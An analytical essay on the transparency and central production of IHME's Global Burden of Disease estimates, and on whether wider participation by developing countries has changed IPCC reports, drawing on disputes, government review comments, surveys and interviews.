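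IHME responded by cataloguing its sources in more detail and releasing code. GBD papers, such as *The burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors by voivodship in Poland*, now come with a completed checklist. Mathers thinks these changes improved transparency considerably, but that fully replicating even specific results is still impossible in practice. The code is of limited use without the adjusted data that go into it.

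The checklist also did not prevent important omissions. GBD 2016, which came out a year after GATHER, excluded deaths from prescription opioids without documenting the change. The next round put them back, and estimated deaths from opioid dependence worldwide rose from 86,200 to 109,500, with almost all of the increase in the United States. An analyst comparing the two rounds could have mistaken the increase for a sudden worsening of the epidemic. Danovaro-Holliday, Gacic-Dobo and colleagues say in *Compliance of WHO and UNICEF estimates of national immunization coverage (WUENIC)* that compliance with GATHER does not indicate the quality of an estimate.

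### The agreement with WHO

WHO and IHME signed their first data-sharing agreement in 2015. The second, in May 2018, envisaged a single GBD study in place of the two sets of estimates. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, WHO's new director-general, had been a founding member of IHME's board.

The merger faced two obstacles from the start. IHME had begun making its own estimates of births and population, so its totals would differ from the UN's even where the death rates matched. China accounted for more than half of the gap in births for 2016, with IHME estimating 11.3 million and the UN 16.8 million. In addition, WHO tried to adopt IHME's index of health coverage in 2018, but the UN expert group responsible for such indicators rejected it. The group thought the index relied too much on modelling and was too far removed from countries' own data for governments to accept.

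The World Bank reached a similar view. It had planned to use IHME's estimates in an index of countries' investment in education and health, but produced its own estimates instead. One of the Bank's staff said that ministers would not recognise numbers with so much missing data filled in, and that filling the gaps would weaken the case for collecting better data.

In 2025 the GBD's mortality paper still referred readers to WHO's separate Global Health Estimates, so the GBD seems not to have replaced them.

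### National partnerships

The Indian Council of Medical Research, the Public Health Foundation of India and IHME jointly run India's state-level work, which is meant to involve national institutions in producing the estimates. They published detailed results for every state in 2017. Part of the earlier difficulty was limited access to central government records. The GBD 2015 paper on causes of death reports that India's Registrar-General had released the verbal autopsies from its national sample survey, covering 2001 to 2013, only for large groupings of the population and not by state. A partnership with Indian research bodies may be better able to get such records than a foreign university.

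National partners do not necessarily control the method. *Burden of 292 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition in Iran* examines questions that mattered locally, including the effects of COVID-19, but follows the GBD's common protocol. *What is the Global Burden of Disease (GBD)?* describes IHME helping Ethiopia's national public health institute build a data centre with its own burden of disease unit. That could give Ethiopian staff the skills to challenge IHME's figures, though IHME's description of its own project is weak evidence that it has.

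These partnerships have mostly been with countries that have strong institutions. Slides from Murray's 2018 presentation, published by IANPHI, the association of national public health institutes, list 22 countries with existing or planned estimates for their regions. Of these, only Ethiopia was then in the low-income group.

WHO once offered more local control by giving national teams spreadsheets prefilled with its estimates for their country, which they could overwrite wherever they had better data. But results become harder to compare if each team makes its own choices. *Recommendations to plan a national burden of disease study* lists comparability, uncertainty ranges and three decades of consistent figures among the benefits of working with IHME instead.

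### The case for central production

Murray and Lopez (2017), in *Measuring global health*, recall that before the GBD, specialists estimated deaths from one disease at a time and tended to overestimate. Added together, their figures exceeded the number of people who had died. A single team can count each death only once. It can also apply a new method to every country and past year at once, which would take separate national teams much longer.

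Some modelling is unavoidable. Stevens, Hogan and Boerma (2016), in *Improving reporting of health estimates*, found that for more than half of 35 health indicators, fewer than three-quarters of countries had data. WHO also uses models to fill such gaps, and it takes most of its figures on years lived with disability from the GBD.

But separate organisations can also agree on consistent numbers. In the early 2000s four international agencies published four different sets of child death rates. In 2004 they formed a joint group to produce one set for the UN. Mathers concedes that keeping many such groups consistent is harder than doing everything in one place. Central production can also be inconsistent between rounds, because each new round revises the whole series, and users cannot easily tell whether health has changed or only the method.

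The GBD's history shows that a large and diverse network does not automatically spread control. It cannot show that concentrated modelling is less accurate, because WHO's estimates also come largely from a central office in Geneva. After the dispute over childhood pneumonia, participants at a meeting convened by the Gates Foundation proposed running both groups' methods on the same data, leaving out one type of data at a time, which would have been a better test. Nobody ran it, because IHME would not share its datasets or software.

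### More estimates from fewer surveys

In August 2026 IHME announced a new grant from the Gates Foundation. The Gates Foundation's *University of Washington Foundation* (2026) records the amount as $540,274,821 over 126 months, or about $51 million a year. The foundation supplies roughly 60 per cent of IHME's budget, according to GeekWire, and is also one of WHO's largest donors. Tichenor and Sridhar see a conflict of interest because the foundation pays for statistics that help measure whether its own health programmes work. The money also makes IHME more financially secure than most of its critics, at a time when aid for health fell by 21 per cent in a single year.

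The grant will expand the GBD from about 925 locations to nearly 5,000 (UW News, *With landmark 10-year investment, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation will*, 2026). IHME does not plan to hire significantly more people, and its staff had already fallen from 469 to 425. Local figures would be more useful to a district health officer than a national average, if they are based on local data.

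Such data may become scarcer because the United States has stopped supporting the Demographic and Health Surveys, household surveys that have been a main source of information on births and child deaths in poorer countries. Bhutta already finds implausible results where data are sparse. GBD 2023 estimates that poor child growth causes several times more ill health in Somalia and Ethiopia than in neighbouring Yemen and Sudan, which does not match other estimates of undernutrition. Bhutta urges countries to invest in their own records, and points to Kyrgyzstan, which maintains a complete national birth registry on an income of around $1,200 per person.

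## Evidence from drafts and review comments on whether Southern participation changed IPCC reports

The IPCC's published drafts and review comments show how a text changed, but not what different authors would have written. A Brazilian author may secure a change that a Dutch author would have made anyway. The best available evidence comes from histories of a few disputes and one statistical study of government comments.

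### The value of a life in the 1995 report

For the IPCC's second assessment, a team of economists wrote a Working Group III chapter on the damage warming would cause. To add deaths to losses such as flooded land, they gave each death a money value. *The Use of Average Damages*, part of the IPCC's 2001 report, explains the usual method. If 100,000 people would each pay $10 to reduce their risk of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $1 million for a measure that saves one life on average. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life.

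The method assigns a lower value to poor people's lives because they can pay less. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995) reported in *Global row over value of human life* that the chapter's values per life ranged from $1.5 million in the richest countries to $100,000 in poorer ones.

The choice affected where the damage seemed to fall. Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, give the draft's annual figures as $180 billion for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and $89 billion for the rest of the world, although the economists expected far more deaths in poorer countries. The draft put worldwide damage at 1.5 to 2 per cent of the world's output. Aubrey Meyer, who campaigned against the chapter from the Global Commons Institute in London, pointed out that the estimated cost of cutting emissions was above 2 per cent, so governments might conclude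 that letting the world warm was cheaper. David Pearce, the University College London economist who led the chapter, denied that the chapter was a case for inaction.

In spring 1995, before the Berlin climate conference, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". That July in Geneva, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries blocked the chapter's summary. They wanted every life to be given the same value, preferably the higher one. Some of the protest came from the North, including from Crispin Tickell, an environmental adviser to Britain's prime minister, who called the figures "ludicrous" in The Independent and wrote to the IPCC's leaders.

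The author team already had a prominent Southern member, Rajendra Pachauri, whom India Environment Portal's *Choppy weather at climate meet* (1995) lists among the economists. Three years earlier he had criticised the World Resources Institute for ignoring equity when it shared out the sinks. He may have objected to the life values in private or accepted the method, but his place on the team did not keep those values out of the chapter. According to Times Higher Education, the chapter had also passed both scientific and government review, so governments had already missed or lost a chance to change it.

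### What the 1995 objections changed

David Pearce refused to revise the chapter and called the dispute one of "scientific correctness versus political correctness". He argued that people with different incomes value risks differently, and that giving every life the rich-country value had no scientific basis. Richard Tol, another of the economists, said the IPCC's task was to review the literature, which contained little about the alternatives.

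Pearce's method makes sense for a health ministry with a fixed budget, because the ministry can save more people by declining very expensive measures. It is harder to defend when one country's emissions kill people in another, because it measures how much the victims could afford to pay to avoid the harm. Meyer and Cooper argued that economists should instead ask how much compensation people would accept, since income does not limit the answer. Meyer also found an inconsistency that did not depend on ethics. The life values assumed poor countries would stay poor, while the IPCC's emissions projections assumed they would grow richer.

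Governments were due to return to the text in Montreal in October. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* that they eventually approved calls the literature controversial and says that most of it came from research on developed countries, often extrapolated to developing ones. It says that economists had no consensus on how to value statistical lives, and that nearly all the studies had valued lives in developing countries at less than lives in developed ones. It adds that using a global average for every life could leave the worldwide total unchanged but would assign much more of the damage to developing countries, and that using the rich-country value would raise the total several times over. In Meyer and Cooper's recalculation, that last change alone raised the total by only about 70 per cent.

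The estimate of worldwide damage became "a few per cent of world GDP". Times Higher Education reported that the summary now said equal values would have reversed the authors' conclusion, but the approved text makes a weaker claim.

A more technical objection seems to have achieved less. The economists had adjusted damage in poor countries for purchasing power, because a dollar buys more there, but divided it by unadjusted national incomes. This put China's loss at 4.7 per cent of GDP, whereas adjusting both figures gives 0.7 per cent. Meyer's institute asked for a correction before the Geneva meeting, and the authors refused. Tol conceded afterwards that the "slip" had survived many reviews, including the IPCC's, but said that the panel could not correct the literature. The approved summary still said that developing countries would generally lose a considerably larger share of GDP. Meyer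 and Cooper's corrected version of one economist's figures had developing countries losing 0.9 per cent and the OECD 1.6 per cent, if the values placed on lives stayed the same.

The dispute also affected the IPCC's next report on the subject, in 2001. That report recalls the controversy and says that many analysts find unequal values unacceptable for a policy that the whole world must decide. It describes using one average value for everyone, about $1 million, which gives more weight to what poorer people are willing to pay. A 1997 paper led by Samuel Fankhauser, whose work had supplied many of the disputed numbers, provided part of the support for this approach. The 1995 objections therefore probably helped create the literature that Tol had said was missing, although the average was still below the value the objecting governments had preferred.

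### The income groups missing from the 2014 summary

Governments changed a summary in a different way in April 2014, when they met in Berlin to approve Working Group III's contribution to AR5. The draft summary broke down emissions by the World Bank's income groups, showing that much of the recent growth had come from upper-middle-income countries, which then included China and Brazil. Developing countries objected, and governments removed the income groups from the summary, though they remained in the full report.

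The 1992 climate convention gives heavier duties to a fixed list of countries that were already industrialised. A chart that grouped countries by current income suggested a different division of responsibility, shortly before governments were to negotiate the Paris Agreement. The choice of categories can affect who seems responsible, as the rule for sharing sinks did in the Delhi dispute of 1991, even if the chart only described where emissions came from.

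People who had worked on the report debated the episode in *Science*. David Victor and two colleagues called for more serious work on how to categorise countries, while Navroz Dubash, a researcher in Delhi, and two others stressed the political implications of how data are presented. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, cite these commentaries among the evidence that IPCC summaries have become more political.

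The objections worked because governments can block a summary, whoever wrote the draft. In 1995 they used this power to add an explanation of a hidden assumption. In 2014 they used it to remove information that ministers might have wanted, which made the summary acceptable to more governments but no more accurate. Showing several groupings side by side would have answered the complaint that one grouping was misleading.

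### Whether AR6 scenarios keep poor countries poor

The dispute over AR6 concerned the integrated assessment models that produce most scenarios for cutting emissions. These models combine energy, land use and the economy, and calculate how to meet a temperature target, usually at the lowest total cost.

Yamina Saheb, an Algerian-French analyst and AR6 author, objected to the scenarios. In The Intercept's *How Scientists From the “Global South” Are Sidelined at the IPCC*, she compares the floor space they allow each person, which rises by 2050 from about 60 to 65 square metres in North America but only from just below 10 to just above 10 in Africa. Jason Hickel, an economic anthropologist who was not on the author teams, objected that the scenarios let rich countries keep growing and using large amounts of energy while limiting energy use in the South. Many of the scenarios also depend on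 burning crops or wood for energy and burying the carbon dioxide. One critic estimated that this would take an area equal to 25 to 80 per cent of today's cropland, and Hickel expects most of it to be in the South.

Hickel blames the concentration of modelling in a few rich-country institutions, and says that Southern researchers with equal resources would have produced fairer options. This claim is plausible but untested. The Intercept names eight institutions that control the modelling, all in Europe, the United States or Japan. However, the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro had six authors in Working Group III, as many as Austria's International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, one of the eight. Comparing scenarios from Southern and Northern teams would test the claim better than looking at authors' nationalities, because a team in Rio might still use the same cost-minimising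 method.

Modellers usually answer that a least-cost scenario shows where emissions cuts are cheapest and leaves open who should pay for them. Rich countries could finance a solar plant in Kenya, for instance. Assumptions about population and income also mostly come from outside the models, so a scenario in which Africans remain poorer is not a recommendation that they remain poorer. The IPCC can add that it reviews published scenarios rather than writing its own.

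The IPCC itself recognised a weakness in this answer in 1995, when its summary said that analysts can separate efficiency from equity only if institutions exist, or can be created, to redistribute the costs. A model that assumes cheap cuts in poor countries without assuming any payments leaves out this condition, on which its defence depends. Payments would not settle Saheb's complaint, because her figures concern how people live, regardless of who pays for the cuts. The 1995 summary also warned that most models represented developing economies badly, which could bias global results.

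The scenarios stayed in AR6, but its approved summary states that most of them make no explicit assumptions about global equity and that the IPCC takes no position on their assumptions. As in 1995, the text discloses a value judgement without offering much of an alternative. The wording does not show whether an author like Saheb or a government prompted the disclosure. Warren Pearce and Mahony, in *The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, describe similar criticism of earlier scenarios, which relied on the same barely existing technology without examining whether anyone would accept the land use.

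### National ties and government comments on the AR6 summary

These disputes attracted attention because the objections were strong, so they may not be typical of ordinary editing. Lorenzo Crippa and Patrick Bayer, political scientists in Glasgow, examined all 4,954 government comments on the draft summary of AR6's Working Group III volume. They asked whether IPCC authors were more likely to accept a comment if it came from the country where those authors worked.

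Two assistants compared the draft with the revised text and recorded whether the report's authors had addressed each comment and whether they had deleted anything in response. Crippa and Bayer excluded comments that covered several passages or made several points, comments from the European Union, and purely editorial comments. That left 3,646, and the main analysis used 3,642. The report's authors incorporated 31 per cent of them and deleted text in response to 8 per cent.

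Each passage of the summary cites the chapters behind it, so comments could be linked to authors. In one American comment, for example, the reviewer asked why solar power had a smaller share of electricity than wind when both had about the same capacity. The figure drew on two chapters with 24 authors, three of whom (12.5 per cent) worked at American universities. The authors rewrote the caption to explain that wind turbines produce about twice as much electricity for the same capacity.

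Comparing countries' success rates directly would be misleading. American comments succeeded 37 per cent of the time, but that may be because a large, well-staffed ministry writes better comments. Crippa and Bayer therefore used fixed effects, which adjust for each government's usual success rate and for how often comments on each passage succeed overall. Suppose British comments normally succeed 40 per cent of the time, and comments on energy demand succeed five percentage points more often than average. British comments on energy demand should then succeed about 45 per cent of the time. If they succeed more often, and the team writing about energy demand has unusually many British academics, the difference counts as evidence of a national tie.

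The predicted chance of acceptance rose from 43 per cent when the team had no academics from a government's country to 63 per cent when they made up about a third of it. The chance was about seven points higher when the team had at least one than when it had none. The table gives the results by type of author, along with those of a later experiment. Figures in brackets are standard errors, and the true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

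| Where the authors work | Chance of incorporation, per 10-point rise in co-nationals' share | Chance of deletion, same rise | Experiment: effect of naming the author's own government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | +7 points (1) | +2 (1) | −3 (5) |
| Universities and research institutes | +5 (2) | +1 (1) | −4 (6) |
| Ministries, companies and elsewhere | +5 (3) | 0 (2) | −18 (8) |

Crippa and Bayer think that career incentives explain the pattern. An academic may gain from government appointments, or from research money if the report highlights a subject that she and her government both favour. Crippa and Bayer argue that direct pressure would show up most among authors employed by ministries, where they found no clear effect. But the estimate for authors outside research is nearly as large as the one for academics, and much less certain, so the data can hardly distinguish between the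 two explanations. The result for deletions is also weak and disappears in several alternative versions of the analysis.

National specialisation is a bigger problem. A country that does a lot of research on energy demand, for example, will probably supply authors on that subject, and its ministry may also send unusually good comments about it. The fixed effects account for a government's general skill and a passage's general difficulty, but not for a government's special knowledge of one subject. Crippa and Bayer adjusted for each comment's length, readability and range of vocabulary, none of which measures whether the comment was right. They also found that governments were no more likely to comment on passages that their own academics had worked on. This makes it less likely that governments chose passages because of national expertise, but their comments on those passages could still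 have been better.

### Why the experiment gave a different result

In late 2025 Crippa and Bayer invited all 1,201 AR5 and AR6 authors to take a survey, and 225 replied. Two-thirds said that IPCC reports influence national research priorities and funding. Almost half had experienced, or heard colleagues describe, a conflict between protecting the report's scientific integrity and promoting their own research. These answers make the career explanation plausible, although people with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

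In an experiment within the survey, each author read six invented IPCC statements, each with an invented government comment, and said whether they would change the text. Half the comments supposedly came from the government of the country where the author worked, and the rest from other governments chosen at random. The main analysis covered 167 authors and 966 decisions.

Authors were about five percentage points less likely to make a change when the comment came from their own government, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Crippa and Bayer estimate that they would have needed about 400 authors to detect an effect of that size reliably. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against a small preference for comments from one's own government, though a large preference would be harder to miss. Authors outside research appeared hostile to their own governments, but this result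 is based on only 19 people.

Crippa and Bayer suggest that the experiment removed two features of real reviews that make favouritism easier. In a real review, authors can justify a change by pointing to the full report, and they decide as a team, so nobody can trace the choice to one person. An author answering alone may be anxious to seem impartial. This explanation could be true, but they admit that they developed it after seeing the results.

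National specialisation could also explain the difference. Authors may accept more real comments from their own governments because those comments are better informed. In the experiment, the same comment appeared under different governments' names, so its quality stayed the same and the preference disappeared, as we would expect if this explanation were right. A larger experiment could let teams of authors consult the relevant chapter while still assigning the governments' names at random. If the preference returned, it would support Crippa and Bayer's explanation.

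### Whether more authors would spread influence or bias

If the link is real, the current distribution of authors helps countries that already have the most influence. The United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and India supplied more than a third of Working Group III's authors, and the United States, France, Britain and Germany sent the most review comments. Moving author positions to Southern institutions would then spread the advantage more evenly.

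The gain for any one country would be modest. One academic in a chapter team of twelve is about 8 per cent of the authors. By Crippa and Bayer's estimate, she would raise her government's success rate by about six percentage points on a passage that drew only on that chapter. Many passages draw on several chapters. On one that cited six chapters and the technical summary, a single author made up less than 2 per cent of the team, which would add about one point. Her government would also have to send comments to benefit, and the analysis covers only 42 of the IPCC's 195 member governments.

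St Kitts and Nevis, Jamaica and St Lucia sent many comments on the summary, and St Lucia's had a high success rate even though the country had few or no authors. Helping ministries write comments may therefore be a cheaper way to give small countries influence.

One objection to wider authorship is that it would only give more governments a way to bias the text. Crippa and Bayer lean towards this view, because they treat the draft before government review as the best approximation of the science and the accepted changes as political. But drafts can be unclear or wrong. The American question about solar power led to a better caption, yet they count it the same way as a change that protected a national interest. More national biases might also fail to balance the text, because governments with opposing interests may agree only on vaguer wording, or on leaving a subject out, as they did with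 the income groups in 2014.

The published drafts would allow a direct test. Experts could judge whether each accepted change brought the summary closer to the evidence in the chapters, without knowing which government's comment had prompted it. If changes that authors accepted from their own governments were as well supported as the rest, the influence of national ties would look more like shared expertise, and adding Southern authors could improve accuracy. If they were less well supported, adding Southern authors might distribute influence more fairly without making the report more reliable.

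Where appointed authors work would matter as well. Crippa and Bayer count authors by the country they work in, because that country's government controls the jobs and grants they are likely to want. If career incentives do work this way, a Kenyan at a British university has more reason to favour comments from the British government than from the Kenyan one. Appointing her would raise the South's share of authors by citizenship but do little to spread influence over the text.

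## Surveys, interviews and records on the IPCC's efforts to widen participation

Authors from poorer countries can contribute little to a report if they cannot afford to travel, get access to journals or get a chance to speak at meetings. The IPCC has been trying to remove these obstacles since 1989. Its records list the help it has given, and authors have described in surveys and interviews how much it helped.

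### The special committee and the travel fund

In June 1989 the IPCC set up a Special Committee on the Participation of Developing Countries. (Tandon dates it to June 1998, presumably a misprint, as the committee reported in 1990.) Five of its ten members were developing countries. In a summary now online (IPCC 2018), the committee named five obstacles: too little information about climate change, poor means of spreading it, too few trained people, weak coordination between ministries, and lack of money.

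The committee asked donors to keep paying for travel, and to consider funding more than one expert per country when a meeting covered several subjects. It also wanted stronger weather services, regional information centres and a national contact point in each country. It offered to monitor progress, but the IPCC's press office told Tandon that the committee's term ended with the first assessment.

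Funding for travel continued after the committee ended. Hughes writes in *Governments* that a trust fund pays for one delegate from each developing country or economy in transition to attend the Panel, and for selected experts to attend author meetings. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, hoped that participation would bring trust. "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" he asked. He said many developing countries did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had played no part.

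The fund covers much of the cost of attending. Prabir Patra, an Indian scientist in Japan and a Working Group I lead author, told Tandon that the IPCC almost always pays for Southern participants, fully or in part. But the fund does not pay for their working time. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere joked that climate change was his "hobby", because no Brazilian source paid for his IPCC work. He recalled that a 200-page draft could attract 1,000 pages of comments, which the authors had to answer one by one.

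Government delegates have a similar problem. At the Panel's 2010 session in South Korea, Hughes saw a room less than half full, with several delegates from developing countries wandering in and out. A long-time observer told her that some had "come for the shopping". She thinks people who say this overlook the staff and money a government needs to follow the IPCC's work between meetings. Eight of the ten countries that spoke longest had a member on the Bureau. A seat lets a government attend Bureau meetings and follow a report's progress, which may help it speak with authority, but governments that are already active are also more likely to seek one.

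Travel funding can also run out before a session ends. On 13 March 2023 governments began meeting to approve the summary of AR6's synthesis report, which combines the findings of the whole cycle. They adopted the text on Sunday 19 March, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023). A former IPCC vice-chair quoted by Hughes complained that the session finished two and a half days late and without many developing countries, because nobody had funded them to stay longer. Their absence may not have changed the text, but they could no longer object to the lines still awaiting approval. Funding a few extra nights would be a cheap way to prevent this.

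### Shared leadership and balanced chapters

Each IPCC Working Group has one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the IPCC tries to pair each chapter's coordinating lead authors the same way. In *We're not quite there yet* (African Arguments, 2024), IPCC chair Jim Skea said that nearly two-thirds of the Bureau came from developing countries and that the quality of participation in meetings was one of the next priorities.

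Pairing coordinating lead authors from developed and developing countries has shared out the titles more evenly than the work. Hughes's 41 interviews during the AR5 and AR6 cycles consistently indicated that the coordinating lead author from the developed country led the chapter. One likely reason is that many coordinating lead authors in rich countries have a research assistant to search the literature and manage references, while those in poorer countries usually have none.

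The co-chairs' technical support units create a larger gap. Up to AR6, only seven countries had hosted one. The United States had promised about $1.5 million a year for Working Group III's unit before ending the contract in 2025, according to CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion*. The trust fund gives co-chairs from developing countries some money for staff or equipment, but Hughes found the amount small by comparison.

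Standring and Lidskog (2021), in *(How) Does Diversity Still Matter for the IPCC?*, found that author teams had become more diverse, but this was only partly true of senior authors. Headcounts for whole teams therefore overstate the diversity of senior authors.

The Bureau can enforce the rule that a chapter should normally have two or more authors from developing countries by sending back a list of authors, as it did with Working Group I's for AR5. But the selectors depend heavily on governments to nominate people. Hughes cites a 2009 IPCC study in which only half of the focal points surveyed in developing countries and economies in transition had nominated anyone for AR4, compared with over 90 per cent in developed countries. These figures probably come from a questionnaire that the IPCC secretariat emailed on 9 September 2009, which drew 38 replies in nine days. Focal points who were too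 busy to nominate anyone may also have been too busy to answer, so the true share that nominated someone could be lower.

One African AR6 author told Tandon that they "never heard back" from their focal point and applied through an observer organization instead. British officials in the early years, by contrast, already knew many of the scientists they nominated because the government had contracted research from them.

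The balance rules also don't cover contributing authors and reviewers, who influence a chapter without belonging to its team. Ho-Lem and colleagues found that 90 per cent of contributing authors in the first four assessments came from industrialised countries. From AR2 to AR5, developing countries supplied an average of 28 per cent of appointed authors but only 13 per cent of reviewers, according to IPCC data that Hughes cites. In AR5 their share of reviewers fell to 11 per cent. A government that has not reviewed the drafts also knows less about the text when it has to approve the summary.

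### Journals, scholarships and training

Yamina Saheb, the Algerian-French AR6 author, told Tandon that access to papers was the biggest barrier for Southern experts, because their universities often cannot afford the subscriptions. For AR4, Working Group I's support unit persuaded several publishers to give authors free access. The IPCC meant to extend this access to every working group for AR5, but Working Group III could only offer a database and encourage authors to share papers. AR6 authors had a library backed by the UN's environment programme, but Saheb found it "very complicated" to get into.

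The IPCC used its 2007 Nobel Peace Prize money to start a scholarship programme for young researchers from developing countries. The scholarships come years before anyone could nominate the recipients as authors, so any effect on author lists would be slow and hard to trace.

Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired Working Group I for AR6, noticed tensions in its early meetings. Americans and Europeans were used to brainstorming and disagreed openly with whoever led the discussion, while people from other cultures, particularly in Asia, thought it rude to speak before being invited. She hired a company to train the authors in how to run meetings, found the result "very useful", and suggested making such training compulsory at least for the Bureau.

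The IPCC has since made training routine. In November 2025 it signed a three-year contract with the consultancy Ernst & Young, which covers sessions for the Bureau, for staff and for each AR7 report's authors. The IPCC's Gender Action Team reports that the first session took place in Paris that December and that 46 people attended one for the Bureau and staff in February 2026. Attendance figures don't show whether discussions have changed, but the support units could find out by recording who speaks in chapter meetings before and after a session. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees doubted that earlier diversity training paid enough attention to people with several disadvantages at once, and mentioned men who are not English speakers.

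### Paid assistants for chapter leaders

The newest measure addresses the shortage of time and staff. In 2026 the research charity Wellcome funded 57 "chapter scientists" for AR7, early-career researchers who help chapter teams with technical work and coordination. The International Centre for Theoretical Physics (ICTP) in Trieste and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, run the scheme. According to ICTP's *Global Climate Excellence*, it pays for stipends, equipment, computing and travel over four years. It is mainly meant to give coordinating lead authors from developing countries the kind of help that their colleagues in richer countries often already have.

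More than 5,000 people applied, and about one in ninety got a place. Those chosen come from 28 countries, with 49 per cent from Asia, 28 per cent from Africa, 19 per cent from Latin America and 4 per cent from Oceania. Women make up 53 per cent. The organisers describe the applications as extremely good, and coordinating lead authors who helped with the selection found it hard to shortlist candidates. Organisers tend to praise their applicants, but the number of applications alone makes it unlikely that a lack of interest explains the shortage of Southern authors. Thousands applied for these paid places, even though many governments nominated few people for unpaid work.

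The scheme would help chapter leaders more than ordinary lead authors like Ana, the invented hydrologist who ran out of time to document her ministry reports. Whether a chapter scientist took on that task would depend on the chapter's leaders. ICTP expects some chapter scientists to become lead authors in later assessments, but nobody can check this until the eighth cycle. An earlier sign of success would be if fewer coordinating lead authors from developing countries reduced their involvement before the end of AR7 than did so in AR6.

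### The task group's survey

The best-known figures on how authors experience the IPCC come from a survey about gender. In January 2019 the secretariat sent it to 1,520 authors, review editors and support staff from the AR5 and AR6 cycles, and 533 replied. The task group that designed the survey also asked about language and developing countries (IPCC, 2019). The table shows some of the answers.

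| Statement | Agreed | Women who disagreed | Men who disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone had an equal opportunity to contribute to the chapter | 83% | 18% | 11% |
| The chapter included all points of view | 77% | 23% | 9% |
| Colleagues treated people with weak English with respect | 76% | 15% | 10% |
| People from developing countries were able to contribute fully | 65% | 30% | 20% |

The first and last rows are hard to reconcile. If the same people answered both, at least 18 per cent thought that everyone had an equal opportunity but did not agree that people from developing countries could contribute fully. They may have meant that the chapter's leaders invited everyone to speak, but some authors lacked the time, papers or English to do so. Other answers suggest that influence was concentrated even in some chapters that decided by consensus. While 85 per cent said their chapter decided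 this way, 44 per cent said that a few scientists controlled its content.

The 65 per cent figure does not measure what authors from developing countries think. About two-thirds of the replies came from Europe and the Americas and only 9 per cent from Africa, so most respondents were probably judging how their colleagues from developing countries fared. The task group published separate answers to this question for women and men but not for developing and developed countries.

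Respondents also chose whether to reply. Half the women did, compared with 28 per cent of the men, and women were more critical. Weighting the answers to match the proportions of men and women invited would only slightly reduce the share who thought developing-country colleagues could not contribute fully, from 25 to about 23 per cent. The opinions of the 987 people who did not reply matter more, but the direction of the error is unknown, because someone who had given up on a chapter might have ignored the email or welcomed the chance to complain.

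Respondents also reported more barriers for others than for themselves. Eight per cent of men and 16 per cent of women said English was an obstacle to their own participation, but 41 per cent of respondents thought it held others back. The task group points out that many observers can report the same person's difficulty. People with weak English may also have been less likely to answer the survey. The most common barrier to respondents' own participation was lack of time, which 55 per cent reported.

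The survey is good evidence that these problems were common enough for many participants to notice. It cannot show whether any of the IPCC's measures reduced them, because the task group ran it only once, near the start of AR6, and some respondents were recalling much earlier reports.

### Why some authors say little

Colleagues can explain an author's silence in a meeting in different ways. In a questionnaire for a 2010 review of the IPCC, one coordinating lead author complained of "far too many politically correct appointments" and said half the lead authors on his AR4 chapter were not competent. A lead author from a developing country wrote that people like him were made welcome by the team but were "out of our intellectual depth".

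Others say that author teams themselves limit participation. Gay-Antaki and Liverman, who studied the experiences of more than 100 women authors, quote an African scientist who said she was qualified, confident and fluent in English but "was never listened to". In the task group's survey, one participant called English proficiency by far the most important reason for not being heard. Another praised the IPCC for including scientists from developing countries, but said how far they could take part depended on the chapter's coordinating lead author.

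These accounts can all be true of different people. Interviews and written comments show that something happened and suggest how, but they don't show how often. They also rarely separate ability from circumstances. For example, a chapter leader may think a colleague is a weaker scientist because she has read fewer of the latest papers, when her library doesn't subscribe to the journals.

The pandemic made differences in authors' working conditions easier to see. In-person meetings had put every author in the same hotel with the same internet connection. AR6 author Julia Steinberger told The Intercept that when the work moved online, poor connections left some authors from developing countries "cut off from the process altogether". Masson-Delmotte also saw gains, because authors who were pregnant or caring for relatives could take part from home. Debra Roberts, who co-chaired Working Group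 II, found that "strong, dominant, often male voices" tended to take over video calls. Online meetings save travel money, but unless someone pays for reliable connections, they may exclude the authors the travel fund was meant to help.

The most critical accounts come from Working Group II, although it had a larger share of women and of authors from developing countries than Working Group I. In *Diversity in IPCC author's composition does not equate to inclusion*, Caretta and Maharaj (2024) drew on their own experience of AR6. Maharaj also led *Adverse Climate*, an essay by 21 people that collects accounts of how Southern authors, people of colour, non-native English speakers and others found their participation limited. The contributors argue that better diversity figures can leave existing power structures in place.

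The two works are not independent, because the same person led one and co-wrote the other. People with good experiences also had less reason to contribute. The complaints still count against the idea that mixed teams automatically become inclusive. Maharaj later became a coordinating lead author for AR7, so public criticism has not kept her out of a senior role.

### Whether participation brought trust

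Bolin's idea implies that a government will trust the IPCC more as more of its own scientists take part. The studies that come closest to testing this are of India and Brazil. They date from the IPCC's first 16 years and give his idea little support.

The IPCC's task group cites Milind Kandlikar and Ambuj Sagar's 1999 study of Indian climate research among those that trace the regional imbalance in IPCC reports to a wider imbalance in climate science. On that view, adding a few Indian authors would not address the main cause. Also in 1999, Frank Biermann found that Indian funding agencies valued lead authorship less than North American and European governments did. If an agency gives a scientist little credit for IPCC work, her involvement is unlikely to improve its opinion of the reports.

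In a 2004 study, Myanna Lahsen found a different problem in Brazil. She reported that IPCC work brought scientists prestige at home and could lead to well-paid consulting. Yet in earlier assessments, the Brazilian government trusted the participating scientists so little that it selected the reviewers of the drafts itself. Bolin's argument depends on a government seeing its scientists as its own representatives. Brazil's government apparently did not, perhaps because many of the scientists had trained in the North and worked closely with colleagues there.

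India objected to the 1995 chapter on the value of a life even though Rajendra Pachauri was one of its authors, which fits the same pattern. Governments do care who leads the IPCC, though. In 2002 the Panel voted on its chair for the first time and replaced Robert Watson with Pachauri. The United States opposed Watson because he had argued for action on climate change, but many members also thought it was time for a chair from a developing country. The vote is evidence that they wanted representation, but not that they trusted the reports more once they had it.

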